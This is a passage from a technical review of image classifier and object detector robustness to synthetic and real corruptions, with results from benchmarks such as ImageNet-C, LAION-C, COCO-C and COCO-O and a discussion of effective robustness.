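| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. Averaged over all the corruptions, the published figures imply that AlexNet's error rises by about 35 points, from 43.5% to about 79%, and ResNet-50's by about 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%. ResNet-50's error on corrupted images is still about 18 points lower than AlexNet's because its error on clean images is nearly 20 points lower.

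This conclusion depends on measuring robustness as an absolute drop in accuracy. ResNet-50 did improve on AlexNet in the share of clean accuracy it keeps, which is about 51% compared with AlexNet's 37%. AlexNet's error under noise is also around 90%, so it can't get much worse.

Relative error also varies widely between corruptions, so "barely changed" is a fair description only of the average. ResNet-50's relative error is 62% for brightness, 79% for fog and 89% for contrast, so it handles these changes better than AlexNet by this measure too. For defocus blur it is 97%, about the same as AlexNet's. ResNet-50 does worse than AlexNet under motion blur (107%), frosted glass (126%), JPEG compression (132%) and the elastic transform (146%).

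Even in 2019, the finding did not hold for every new network. DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine features from more layers or parallel branches, had relative scores well below 100. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50, so clean accuracy can't explain its better score on corrupted images.

Changing the training or the input also helped, without a new architecture. Adding copies of the training photographs repainted in the style of artworks lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Evening out each picture's local contrast before classification, with a short round of further training, lowered it from 76.7 to 74.5. But a standard noise-removal filter raised it to 82.1, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from pictures without noise.

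Later classifiers score much better on ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 classifiers with an accuracy of at least 60%, which corresponds to an mCE of roughly 50 or lower. ResNet-50's accuracy was about 39% in 2019. The AlexNet-to-ResNet result covers networks from 2012 to 2016, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### ImageNet-P and small successive changes

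A companion test, ImageNet-P, includes whole-image shifts and rotations. It measures whether a classifier's answer stays the same as a picture gradually changes. The test turns each validation image into a sequence of more than 30 frames. In a shift sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. Other sequences rotate, tilt, rescale, brighten or blur the picture, or add snow or noise.

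The flip probability is the share of steps at which the top label changes:

flip probability = label changes between neighbouring frames ÷ pairs of neighbouring frames

Noise frames do not build on one another, so the program compares each one with the clean picture instead. The flip rate is a classifier's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. The last column below is the product of the two published columns.

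| Change | AlexNet flip probability | ResNet-50 flip rate | ResNet-50 flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Scale | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |
| Brightness | 4.9% | 62% | 3.0% |
| Motion blur | 9.3% | 64% | 6.0% |

A flip probability of 4.8% means that ResNet-50 changes its answer about one and a half times, on average, while a picture slides 30 pixels. The rows can't be compared with each other, because a step of rotation is not equivalent to a step of scaling. Flip probability also doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

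The newer networks are clearly better than AlexNet on this test. ResNet-50, for example, has a mean flip rate of 58% over all ten changes. Part of ResNet-50's advantage may reflect its higher accuracy, which Hendrycks and Dietterich found no natural way to correct for. A good result on one of their tests does not guarantee a good result on the other. ResNet-18 has a lower mCE than VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9) but a higher mean flip rate (72.8% against 66.9%).

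One of the largest gains in stability came from a defence against adversarial attacks, which cut the flip probability of a ResNet-50 by 41% on a smaller version of the test. Attackers had already found ways around this defence, so a method that fails to stop attacks can still help with ordinary changes.

### How one classifier responds to different corruptions

A more recent paper, *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026), reports results at every severity for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet100-C, which is ImageNet-C restricted to 100 of its classes. DeiT-S classifies 80.9% of the clean images correctly. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, under nine of the corruptions.

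| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 78.8 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 65.5 |
| Contrast | 72.3 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 44.4 | 19.5 |
| Defocus blur | 63.5 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 |
| Motion blur | 70.3 | 62.9 | 53.2 | 43.2 | 37.3 |
| Zoom blur | 63.0 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Fog | 68.0 | 62.4 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 38.3 |
| Frost | 73.2 | 66.5 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 54.1 |
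| Snow | 66.9 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 41.9 |
| Elastic transform | 75.2 | 67.2 | 74.7 | 72.1 | 62.5 |

Between severities 1 and 5, DeiT-S's accuracy falls from 63.5% to 25.9% under defocus blur but only from 78.8% to 65.5% under the brightness change. Contrast is also a change of light, but at severity 5, which leaves only a twentieth of the original contrast, it lowers accuracy more than any blur does. The differences between rows partly reflect the chosen settings.

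Averages over the severities can also hide differences between corruptions. DeiT-S averages between 53% and 55% under contrast, motion blur, zoom blur and fog, but zoom blur is harmful from the lowest severity and then gets worse slowly, whereas contrast does little harm up to severity 3 and becomes the worst of the four at severity 5.

For some corruptions, images at a higher severity level can be easier to classify. DeiT-S does better at severity 3 than at severity 2 under snow, and much better under the elastic transform (74.7% against 67.2%). Levels can also differ between programs. Becker and colleagues found that two programs offering "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 do not match in their levels.

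Which of two classifiers does better on the same pictures can depend on the severity of the corruption. Akkaya and colleagues also tested their own variant of DeiT-S, which fully processes only about half of the image patches at each stage. It beats DeiT-S on average at every severity. Under defocus blur, however, it leads by 1.4 points at severity 1 and trails by 5 points at severity 5, and the reversal is almost the same under the contrast corruption. A user who expects badly focused pictures would therefore do better with the ordinary DeiT-S.

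### Corruptions that take account of distance

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, address both the uneven severities and the lack of realism. ImageNet-C blurs a whole picture equally, but a real lens keeps objects at one distance sharp and blurs the rest. Their program divides the scene into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to how far it lies from the point of focus, and recombines them. In their motion blur, near objects smear more than far ones, and their fog thickens with distance. They set each severity so that, on a standard measure of structural similarity, the altered pictures are on average as similar to the originals as the matching ImageNet-C pictures are. Severity 3 of their motion blur is therefore comparable with severity 3 of ImageNet-C's, but severities are still not comparable between different corruptions, such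 as motion blur and fog.

For ImageNet photographs, a neural network estimates the distances. To test the effect of using estimates, Kar and colleagues took indoor scenes with known distances and made each corruption twice, once from the true distances and once from estimates. A test model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. The model predicted the orientation of surfaces, not the names of objects, so this is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

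ImageNet classifiers rank in nearly the same order on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions involving training methods. ANT trains on noise designed to be as harmful as possible, while AugMix trains on blends of several randomly altered copies of each picture. ANT does better than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two are about equal on the new corruptions. Adding AugMix to a third method, DeepAugment, also helps much less on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C.

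### Training images that resemble the test

One would expect such exceptions if some training methods work by making training pictures look like the test pictures. The rule against training on the 15 corruptions does not prevent this. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something close to motion blur without a blur program. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports a small experiment in which training with overlaid geometric changes made classifiers much better at classifying motion-blurred pictures, while training with colour changes did not help.

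To test the idea more widely, they measured how similar a training method is to a corruption. They ran original and altered images through a network and recorded the average change in its last layer of features, f. The distance is

d = smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

where a runs over 100,000 samples of the training alterations and c over samples of the corruption. Taking the smallest value makes sense because networks can learn from rare examples. In one test, a classifier coped well with impulse noise until almost none of its training pictures contained any.

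Mintun and colleagues then trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error increased with the distance between the training pictures and the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, possibly because f represents overall changes in lightness poorly.

The new test, ImageNet-C-bar, contains ten corruptions chosen from 30 candidates to be as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible. They include sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. The severities are set so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 makes about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. Every model in the table below is a ResNet-50, so only the training differs.

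| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

All seven special methods do worse on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, and their ranking changes. Patch Gaussian is 8.8 points better than ordinary training on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 points better on ImageNet-C-bar, where it falls behind AutoAugment. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix stays in first place and keeps more than half of its advantage. Of five classifiers whose robustness comes mainly from something other than altered training pictures, three do better on the new corruptions and two do slightly worse,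 so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

This is strong evidence that a good ImageNet-C score can overstate how well a training method prepares a classifier for unexpected corruptions. The gains are still useful, because a classifier trained on something like blur can handle blur, and few users will encounter checkerboard corruption. The table also shows that training alone changed one network's ImageNet-C error by 17 points, about as much as the change in architecture from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

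### Training images from the web

Many recent classifiers learn from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, and no rule can keep blurred, dark or foggy ones out of such a collection. Li and colleagues searched LAION, one such public collection, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They argue that a high score may reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones.

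Their test, LAION-C, uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture from small tiles of other photographs, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third displaces parts of it, as in a faulty video. Two more cover the picture, one with shapes and the other with patches of other images. The last, the luminance checkerboard, lays a 14-by-14 grid over the picture and alternately brightens and darkens the squares. Classifiers and 19 human volunteers sorted the distorted pictures into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 6%. The table shows accuracy averaged over five strengths of distortion.

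| Classifier or observer | All six distortions | Luminance checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| EVA giant (vision transformer) | 67.5% | 97.2% |
| ViT-L trained on web images and captions | 57.8% | 98.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL trained on LAION | 54.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 19.9% | 23.4% |
| Best human observer | 55.2% | 63.4% |
| Average human observer | 47.0% | 53.1% |

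Rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C agree fairly well. Across the 40 classifiers with at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is 0.66. If there are no ties, about five out of six pairs of classifiers come in the same order on both tests. The agreement would probably be higher if weaker classifiers were included. It suggests that high ImageNet-C scores don't come only from familiarity with blur and noise, which should not help a classifier with LAION-C's bent lines and checkerboards. Familiarity may still account for part of the scores. When Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on the LAION-C distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%.

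LAION-C is less useful as a guide to ordinary conditions. A perturbation should not change a person's answer, but the average volunteer misclassified more than half of these images. At the strongest setting, the added patches hide about 92% of the object. A classifier that still identifies it is probably using the background, which would not help a car detect a pedestrian in fog.

### Weather made by an image generator

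In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) instead try to make the changes more realistic. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. For each class and kind of change, they train a small add-on that pushes the picture towards, say, "dog in heavy snow", with adjustable strength. They leave the add-on off for the first quarter of the steps, while the layout forms, so the same dog stays in the same place as the snow gets deeper. The 14 changes are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust, sandstorm and eight artistic styles, such as cartoon and painting.

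A generator can also ruin the object itself, so an automatic filter discards pictures that no longer show the right class. When people checked the remaining pictures, only about 1% were wrong.

Dünkel and colleagues can adjust the strength of each change, so they can record the strength at which a classifier first fails on each picture, much like the minimal perturbations found by search. Failures build up gradually under snow, but most failures under the cartoon style come suddenly at a medium strength, perhaps because classifiers start to predict "comic book", an ImageNet class. Rankings among more than 40 classifiers vary with the kind and strength of the change. For instance, a standard vision transformer beats its rivals at low strength in the painting style but falls behind them at high strength. This example is weaker evidence about weather because it involves style.

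Dünkel and colleagues also report relative corruption error, again normalised by AlexNet. The networks in their main comparison range from 57% to 93%, so all of them lose less accuracy than AlexNet. Part of the improvement since 2019 probably comes from the change of test, because ResNet-152 scores 79% here, whereas ResNet-50, a shallower network of much the same design, scored 105% on ImageNet-C.

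The generated weather may also be milder than real weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested it on both real and generated bad weather. Its accuracy on the generated pictures stayed around 95% up to medium strength and then fell, most of all in fog, but remained higher than on photographs of real bad weather. They attribute the gap to other differences among the real photographs, such as size and image quality.

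## Detectors on synthetic corruptions of fixed severity

The corruptions in ImageNet-C work on any photograph, so they can test detectors as well as classifiers. Michaelis and colleagues rewrote the program that produces them to handle images of any size, then applied all 15 corruptions, at all five severities, to three collections of labelled images. The corrupted versions are PASCAL-C and COCO-C, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes-C, which contains street scenes. As with ImageNet-C, researchers are not supposed to train on the 15 corruptions.

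A detector's main score is its mAP averaged over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. These benchmarks do not scale scores by those of a reference model, as ImageNet-C does with AlexNet, so a corruption that lowers every detector's mAP to near zero has little effect on the ranking.

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone keeps 60% of its clean score on PASCAL-C, 50% on COCO-C and 33% on Cityscapes-C. Cityscapes has many small objects, which may explain its low figure. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring, because PASCAL-C accepts any box with an overlap of at least 0.5, while the other two average over the ten COCO thresholds, most of which are stricter.

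### Better backbones and more elaborate heads

Michaelis and colleagues gave several detectors the same backbone, which helps separate the backbone's effect from the head's. In the table, Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an extra part that outlines each object, and Cascade R-CNN adjusts its boxes in several stages. Deformable convolutions are backbone filters that adapt their shape to the image.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP on COCO-C | Retained |
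|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, deformable | 40.0 | 22.4 | 56% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 50% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 50% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50% |

Deformable convolutions in the backbone raise Faster R-CNN's clean score by 3.7 points, and a cascade head raises it by 4.1. On corrupted images, the deformable convolutions add 4.2 points, but the cascade head adds only 1.9. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a better head can't recover information that the backbone has lost.

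Faster R-CNN lost roughly the same number of points whichever backbone it had, except under blur, where the drop depended on the backbone.

Whether a detector had one stage or two made no difference here. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the one-stage RetinaNet and the two-stage Faster R-CNN both retain 50% of their performance.

### Training on repainted photographs

Michaelis and colleagues also tried repainting the training photographs in the style of artworks, which had helped ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Repainting replaces the textures but keeps the objects in place, so the detector should learn to rely less on texture. The table gives Faster R-CNN's scores on clean and corrupted images and, in brackets, the share of the clean score it retained.

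| Test set | Ordinary training images | Repainted only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | 80.5 → 48.6 (60%) | 68.0 → 50.0 (74%) | 80.4 → 56.2 (70%) |
| COCO-C | 36.3 → 18.2 (50%) | 21.5 → 14.1 (66%) | 34.6 → 20.4 (59%) |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 → 12.2 (33%) | 28.5 → 14.7 (52%) | 36.3 → 17.2 (47%) |

Training on both kinds of image gives the best corrupted score on all three sets and lowers the clean score by at most 1.7 points. Retained performance can be misleading on its own. In the COCO-C row, the detector trained only on repainted images retains the largest share, 66%, but scores the lowest of the three on both corrupted and clean images.

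Repainted pictures can also be added earlier, while the backbone is being trained to classify ImageNet pictures. In that experiment, they raised the detector's score on corrupted pictures from 45.7 to 50.6 on PASCAL-C but only from 15.5 to 16.0 on COCO-C. A detector seems to gain only some of the robustness its backbone gained as a classifier.

### Light, blur, fog and snow

A corruption that changes the pixels a lot doesn't necessarily do much harm. On PASCAL-C, Faster R-CNN tended to keep slightly more of its score under corruptions with larger pixel changes (a correlation of 0.45). Michaelis and colleagues explain that fog and brightness alter the whole picture but leave its local structure intact. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but lowers the score drastically.

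They tested fog more closely on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes to which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool added fog that thickens with distance. The table gives Faster R-CNN's mAP at each thickness β.

| Training images | Clear | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Repainted only | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

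With ordinary training, the detector keeps 51% of its score in the thickest fog, compared with an average of 33% across the corruptions in Cityscapes-C. The detector trained only on repainted images scores eight points lower than the ordinary one in clear weather but four points higher in the thickest fog.

Fog can be far more harmful in other tasks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that YOLOv5m, trained to detect drones, falls from 95.6 to 4.8 mAP in the heaviest fog, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

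When Munir and colleagues tested the same architecture earlier, its score fell to 47.9 in torrential rain and 21.9 under heavy motion blur. A drone usually appears as a small shape against a plain sky, and fog removes what little contrast it has.

Strong blur and snow also sharply reduce detection scores. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance footage, reports that DETR's mAP falls below 10% under motion blur at severity 5. Deformable-DETR, a later version, drops to about a third of its clean score under either motion blur or snow.

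Training detectors on foggy images greatly improves their performance in fog. In the drone tests, it raised YOLOv5m's score in moderate fog from 22.9 to 82.9. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found the same pattern for three sizes of YOLO11, whose scores also varied less across fog levels. But the training fog in such experiments closely resembles the test fog, so the gains are weak evidence about performance in other kinds of bad weather.

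### A second benchmark called COCO-C

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the name COCO-C for a different benchmark, which they describe on their project page, *real worldbenchmark*. It has a companion, BDD100K-C, made from driving scenes. The corruptions imitate damage to a camera and faults in the software that turns its sensor readings into a picture. The list in *real word corruptions* has 16 entries:

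- five kinds of camera damage, including fog, an obstructed lens and a broken focus motor
- eight image-processing faults, such as wrong white balance and faulty colour conversion
- three circuit-board faults, such as memory errors

Scores on the two versions of COCO-C are not comparable, even for corruptions with the same name. Becker and colleagues measured both versions with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The 2024 fog is milder than the 2019 fog at severity 1 (0.16 against 0.21) but much stronger at severity 5 (0.69 against 0.40).

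Liu and colleagues tested 12 detectors and found that corruptions involving colour were especially harmful. The 15 main corruptions of 2019 include no change of colour balance, so a good score on that benchmark is little evidence that a detector can handle one. However, part of the finding may be due to how strong the corruptions were set. Becker and colleagues found that faulty colour conversion at severity 5 has an LPIPS of 0.76, among the largest changes in the set, while wrong white balance reaches only 0.10.

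Liu and colleagues also found that a detector with a high clean mAP may still be vulnerable. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 detectors and found a strong correlation between clean and corrupted scores, but such a correlation allows exceptions. In the 2019 results, for example, Cascade Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scores 2.7 points higher than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 on clean images but 0.2 points lower on corrupted ones.

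The 12 detectors included one-stage, two-stage and transformer models. Liu and colleagues recommend one-stage detectors for use across different kinds of scene, but found that transformer detectors were less likely to miss objects. These findings are compatible because mAP also penalises false and badly placed boxes, so a detector that outputs more boxes may miss fewer objects without scoring higher.

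### Recent YOLO models and RT-DETR

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a method for making models more robust to corruption and gives clean and corrupted scores for older detectors and two YOLO models. Its results for the older detectors are within about 1.5 points of those from 2019, which suggests it uses the 2019 version of COCO-C. The table shows the scores without the new method.

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP on COCO-C | Absolute drop | Retained |
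|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 47% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.5 | 18.9 | 21.6 | 47% |
| RetinaNet | 36.3 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 47% |
| YOLOv5s | 39.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 50% |
| YOLOv8s | 46.1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 55% |

YOLOv8s is clearly the best on corrupted images, but it loses about as many points as Faster R-CNN. Its lead over Faster R-CNN is 8.5 points on clean images and 8.0 on COCO-C. The YOLO models have different backbones and training procedures, so their results are not good evidence for one-stage detectors in general. The new method raises YOLOv8s to 27.0 on COCO-C but lowers its clean score to 45.0.

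RT-DETR, a transformer detector designed to run in real time, has a clean mAP on COCO of 53.1 with a ResNet-50 backbone and 54.3 with ResNet-101, according to *YOLO26* (2026). *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of RT-DETR with YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11 on COCO images, each with one of the 2019 corruptions applied. All four models performed steadily worse as severity increased, with no sign that the transformer design prevents this decline.

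*Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (2024) reports that, on wildfire images at one level of noise, RT-DETR lost 87% of its mAP, while the much smaller YOLOv8n lost 51%. RT-DETR also detected smoke in noisy pictures that contained neither smoke nor clouds. The test covers only one task and one kind of corruption, but it shows that a newer and larger detector is not always more robust.

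*VLOD-TTA* (2025) found that the mAP of YOLO-World, a detector that accepts any object name as text, approaches zero under strong noise and pixelation.

A detector's confidence gives little warning of mild corruption. Becker and colleagues measured how often a warning signal was higher for a random corrupted image than for a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. A signal based on RetinaNet's confidences scored 53% at severity 1 and 78% at severity 5. A small network trained to recognise degraded images using YOLOv10's features scored 89% at severity 1 and 97% at severity 5.

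### Shifts, rotations and changes of scale

Neither version of COCO-C shifts or rotates whole images. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, tested whether a detector's boxes move correctly when the image shifts. They placed each COCO image on a slightly larger black background so that the shifts cut nothing off. For shifts of up to one pixel, each image has four possible positions.

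They then looked for the positions that give the best and worst scores. Because average precision pools the boxes from all images, an exact search over COCO's 5,000 test images would have to try 2^10,000 combinations. Their program instead takes one image at a time, tries each position with the other images fixed, and keeps the best or worst. The table gives average precision at an overlap of 0.5.

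| Detector | Unshifted | Worst positions | Best positions | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

A one-pixel shift can therefore matter as much as the choice of detector. CenterNet is the most sensitive, even though it has the deepest backbone and is the only one of the three trained on randomly cropped images. The unshifted score lies roughly midway between the highest and lowest scores, so a random shift should leave the overall score about the same, but it changes which objects the detector finds. In one example, RetinaNet labelled the same animal an elephant in one position and a cow in another.

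Larger shifts widen the range. On a sample of 100 images, RetinaNet's range grew from 6.2 points for shifts of up to one pixel to 21.5 points for shifts of up to 15 pixels. Part of this growth comes from searching 256 positions per image instead of four.

One cause is that networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only some positions, and a small shift changes which values they keep. Blurring the features slightly before each reduction lowered Faster R-CNN's range from 6.4 to 4.6 points and barely changed its score on unshifted images. Giving CenterNet a finer output grid lowered its range only from 8.1 to 7.6 points. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) found similar instability in a text detector after shifts of one or two pixels.

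*REOBench* (2025) reports results for rotation and scale on aerial photographs. The table shows the results for a detector built on SatMAE, a vision transformer for satellite images.

| Change | mAP | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | – |
| Shift | 60.9 | 1.4 |
| Haze | 59.3 | 3.0 |
| Motion blur | 56.9 | 5.4 |
| Brightness and contrast | 56.8 | 5.5 |
| Rotation | 56.6 | 5.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 55.4 | 6.9 |
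| Scale | 51.6 | 10.7 |

Of these corruptions, changing the scale does the most damage, and rotation does about as much as motion blur. The results may not carry over to street scenes, because objects seen from above already appear at many angles in the training images, while cars and pedestrians photographed from the ground are nearly always upright.

### Weather added to a clear photograph

Adding synthetic fog to a clear photograph changes how visible things are, but not what is in the scene. On a real foggy day, drivers switch on their headlights, roads may be wet, there may be fewer cyclists, and water may collect on the lens. A detector could handle synthetic fog and still fail because of these other changes.

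Synthetic fog can also make a detector look worse than it is. The ground-truth boxes come from the clear photograph and still count even where the fog hides the object. At β = 0.02 per metre, a car 200 metres away keeps only 2% of its original contrast. A person might not see it either, but missing it still lowers the detector's score.

Results also depend on the program that makes the fog. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tests detectors on the distance-based corruptions of Kar and colleagues, among others. The detectors fail almost completely on the fog and motion blurs in that set but score reasonably on most other corruptions. This is surprising, since Kar and colleagues set the strengths to match those of ImageNet-C. Some of the failure may come from how the program handles COCO images.

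Becker and colleagues' warning network provides indirect evidence that real weather differs from synthetic weather. It scored 97% at separating clean images from synthetic corruptions at severity 5, but only 77% for real dense fog and 69% for real heavy snow. Training it on synthetic weather raised the fog and snow scores to 82% and 72%.

For segmentation models, which label every pixel, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found a strong correlation between results on synthetic corruptions and results under adverse real-world conditions. It tested detectors only on synthetic corruptions.

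## Tests on real photographs, real weather and driving systems

Researchers disagree about whether classifiers that do well on synthetic corruptions also do well on real photographs taken under new conditions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes rarely carried over to real ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) used a collection of real blurry photographs and found that the classifiers that did best on synthetic blur generally did best on real blur too. The two papers mostly tested different kinds of change, which explains much of the disagreement.

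### Effective robustness

A classifier that is more accurate on ordinary photographs is usually more accurate on unusual ones as well. Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether special training methods do more than this. They plotted 78 ordinary classifiers by their accuracy on the clean test set and on a shifted one, and fitted a line β to the points. They then define

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

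In an invented example, three ordinary classifiers score 60%, 70% and 80% on clean photographs and 45%, 56% and 67% on a new set. The line through these points is

β(x) = 1.1·x − 21

Someone now retrains the best of the three classifiers with a method meant to make it robust. Its clean accuracy falls to 76% and its accuracy on the new set to 66%. The line predicts 1.1 × 76 − 21 = 62.6%, so the retrained classifier has an effective robustness of 3.4 points. But it is one point less accurate on the new photographs than it was before retraining. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should make both numbers positive. The two measures have also conflicted in actual tests. On neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average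 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

Taori and colleagues fit the line to ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) instead of the accuracy a, so its predictions never exceed 100%. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure.

Taori and colleagues compared the specially trained classifiers' effective robustness on synthetic corruptions with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and found a correlation of only 0.24. Several classifiers were far above the line on corruptions but almost exactly on it for ImageNetV2. The main exceptions were some classifiers trained on much more data, and their gains were small. One trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Another trained on the same images was slightly below the line.

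This is good evidence against treating an average corruption score as a measure of general robustness. It is weaker evidence about blur, fog or darkness, because ImageNetV2's makers did not select photographs for those conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a reanalysis that attributes most of the usual accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to a bias in how its makers selected photographs. Correcting for that bias shrinks the drop from between 11 and 14 points to about 3.6.

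Taori and colleagues accept that robustness to a particular corruption may still predict robustness to a particular real change. In their results, robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted accuracy on new datasets better than robustness to most other corruptions did. But classifiers trained on those two corruptions gained little on the new datasets.

### Real blurry photographs

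Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names and the word "blurry", and kept 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The longer version of *The Many Faces of Robustness* compares error rates on these Real Blurry Images with average error rates on the four ImageNet-C blurs. Every classifier in the comparison except ResNet-152 is a ResNet-50.

| Classifier | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur |
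|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65% | 58.7% |
| Added attention modules | 62% | 56.5% |
| Speckle noise in training | 62% | 56.9% |
| Stylised images | 61% | 56.7% |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K (about ten times the data) | 59% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |

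The classifiers rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. Everything that helps with synthetic blur also helps with real blur, and adversarial training hurts performance on both.

The synthetic test seems to be a good guide to which classifier handles blur best, but it overstates the gains. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real blur. AugMix and DeepAugment used separately also keep less than half of their gains, whereas the larger network and the extra data keep nearly two thirds. This fits the earlier finding that some training methods help partly because the pictures they train on resemble the test corruptions.

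The blurry photographs have no sharp versions, so nobody can tell how much of the 58.7% error comes from the blur itself. A photograph that its owner labelled as blurry may also have an awkward subject or poor light.

In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the special training methods did little against some real changes. They trained classifiers to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America. ResNet-50's error was 27.2% on similar photographs and 28.6% on photographs from an older camera, but 56.7% on photographs from France. The best of four training methods lowered the error in France only to 55.4%. French shops look different, and classifiers don't learn what they look like from these methods, which mostly change textures and fine detail.

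### Detectors on COCO-O

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest test of detectors on unaltered images. They searched the web for the 80 kinds of object in COCO and labelled 26,624 objects in 6,782 images. The images fall into six groups: bad weather (rain, snow and fog), paintings, handmade objects such as toys and origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. They tested more than 100 detectors.

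Only the weather group in COCO-O, with 961 images, consists of ordinary perturbations as this report defines them. The other groups change what the object is made of or how someone has drawn it. Faster R-CNN loses about 56% of its mAP on COCO-O, compared with 50% on COCO-C. Its mAP on COCO-O varies widely between groups, with 25.1 in bad weather and 9.8 on sketches.

Mao and colleagues also use effective robustness. They fitted their line to 11 older detectors, which gives

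effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

A detector that keeps exactly 45% of its clean score therefore gets zero.

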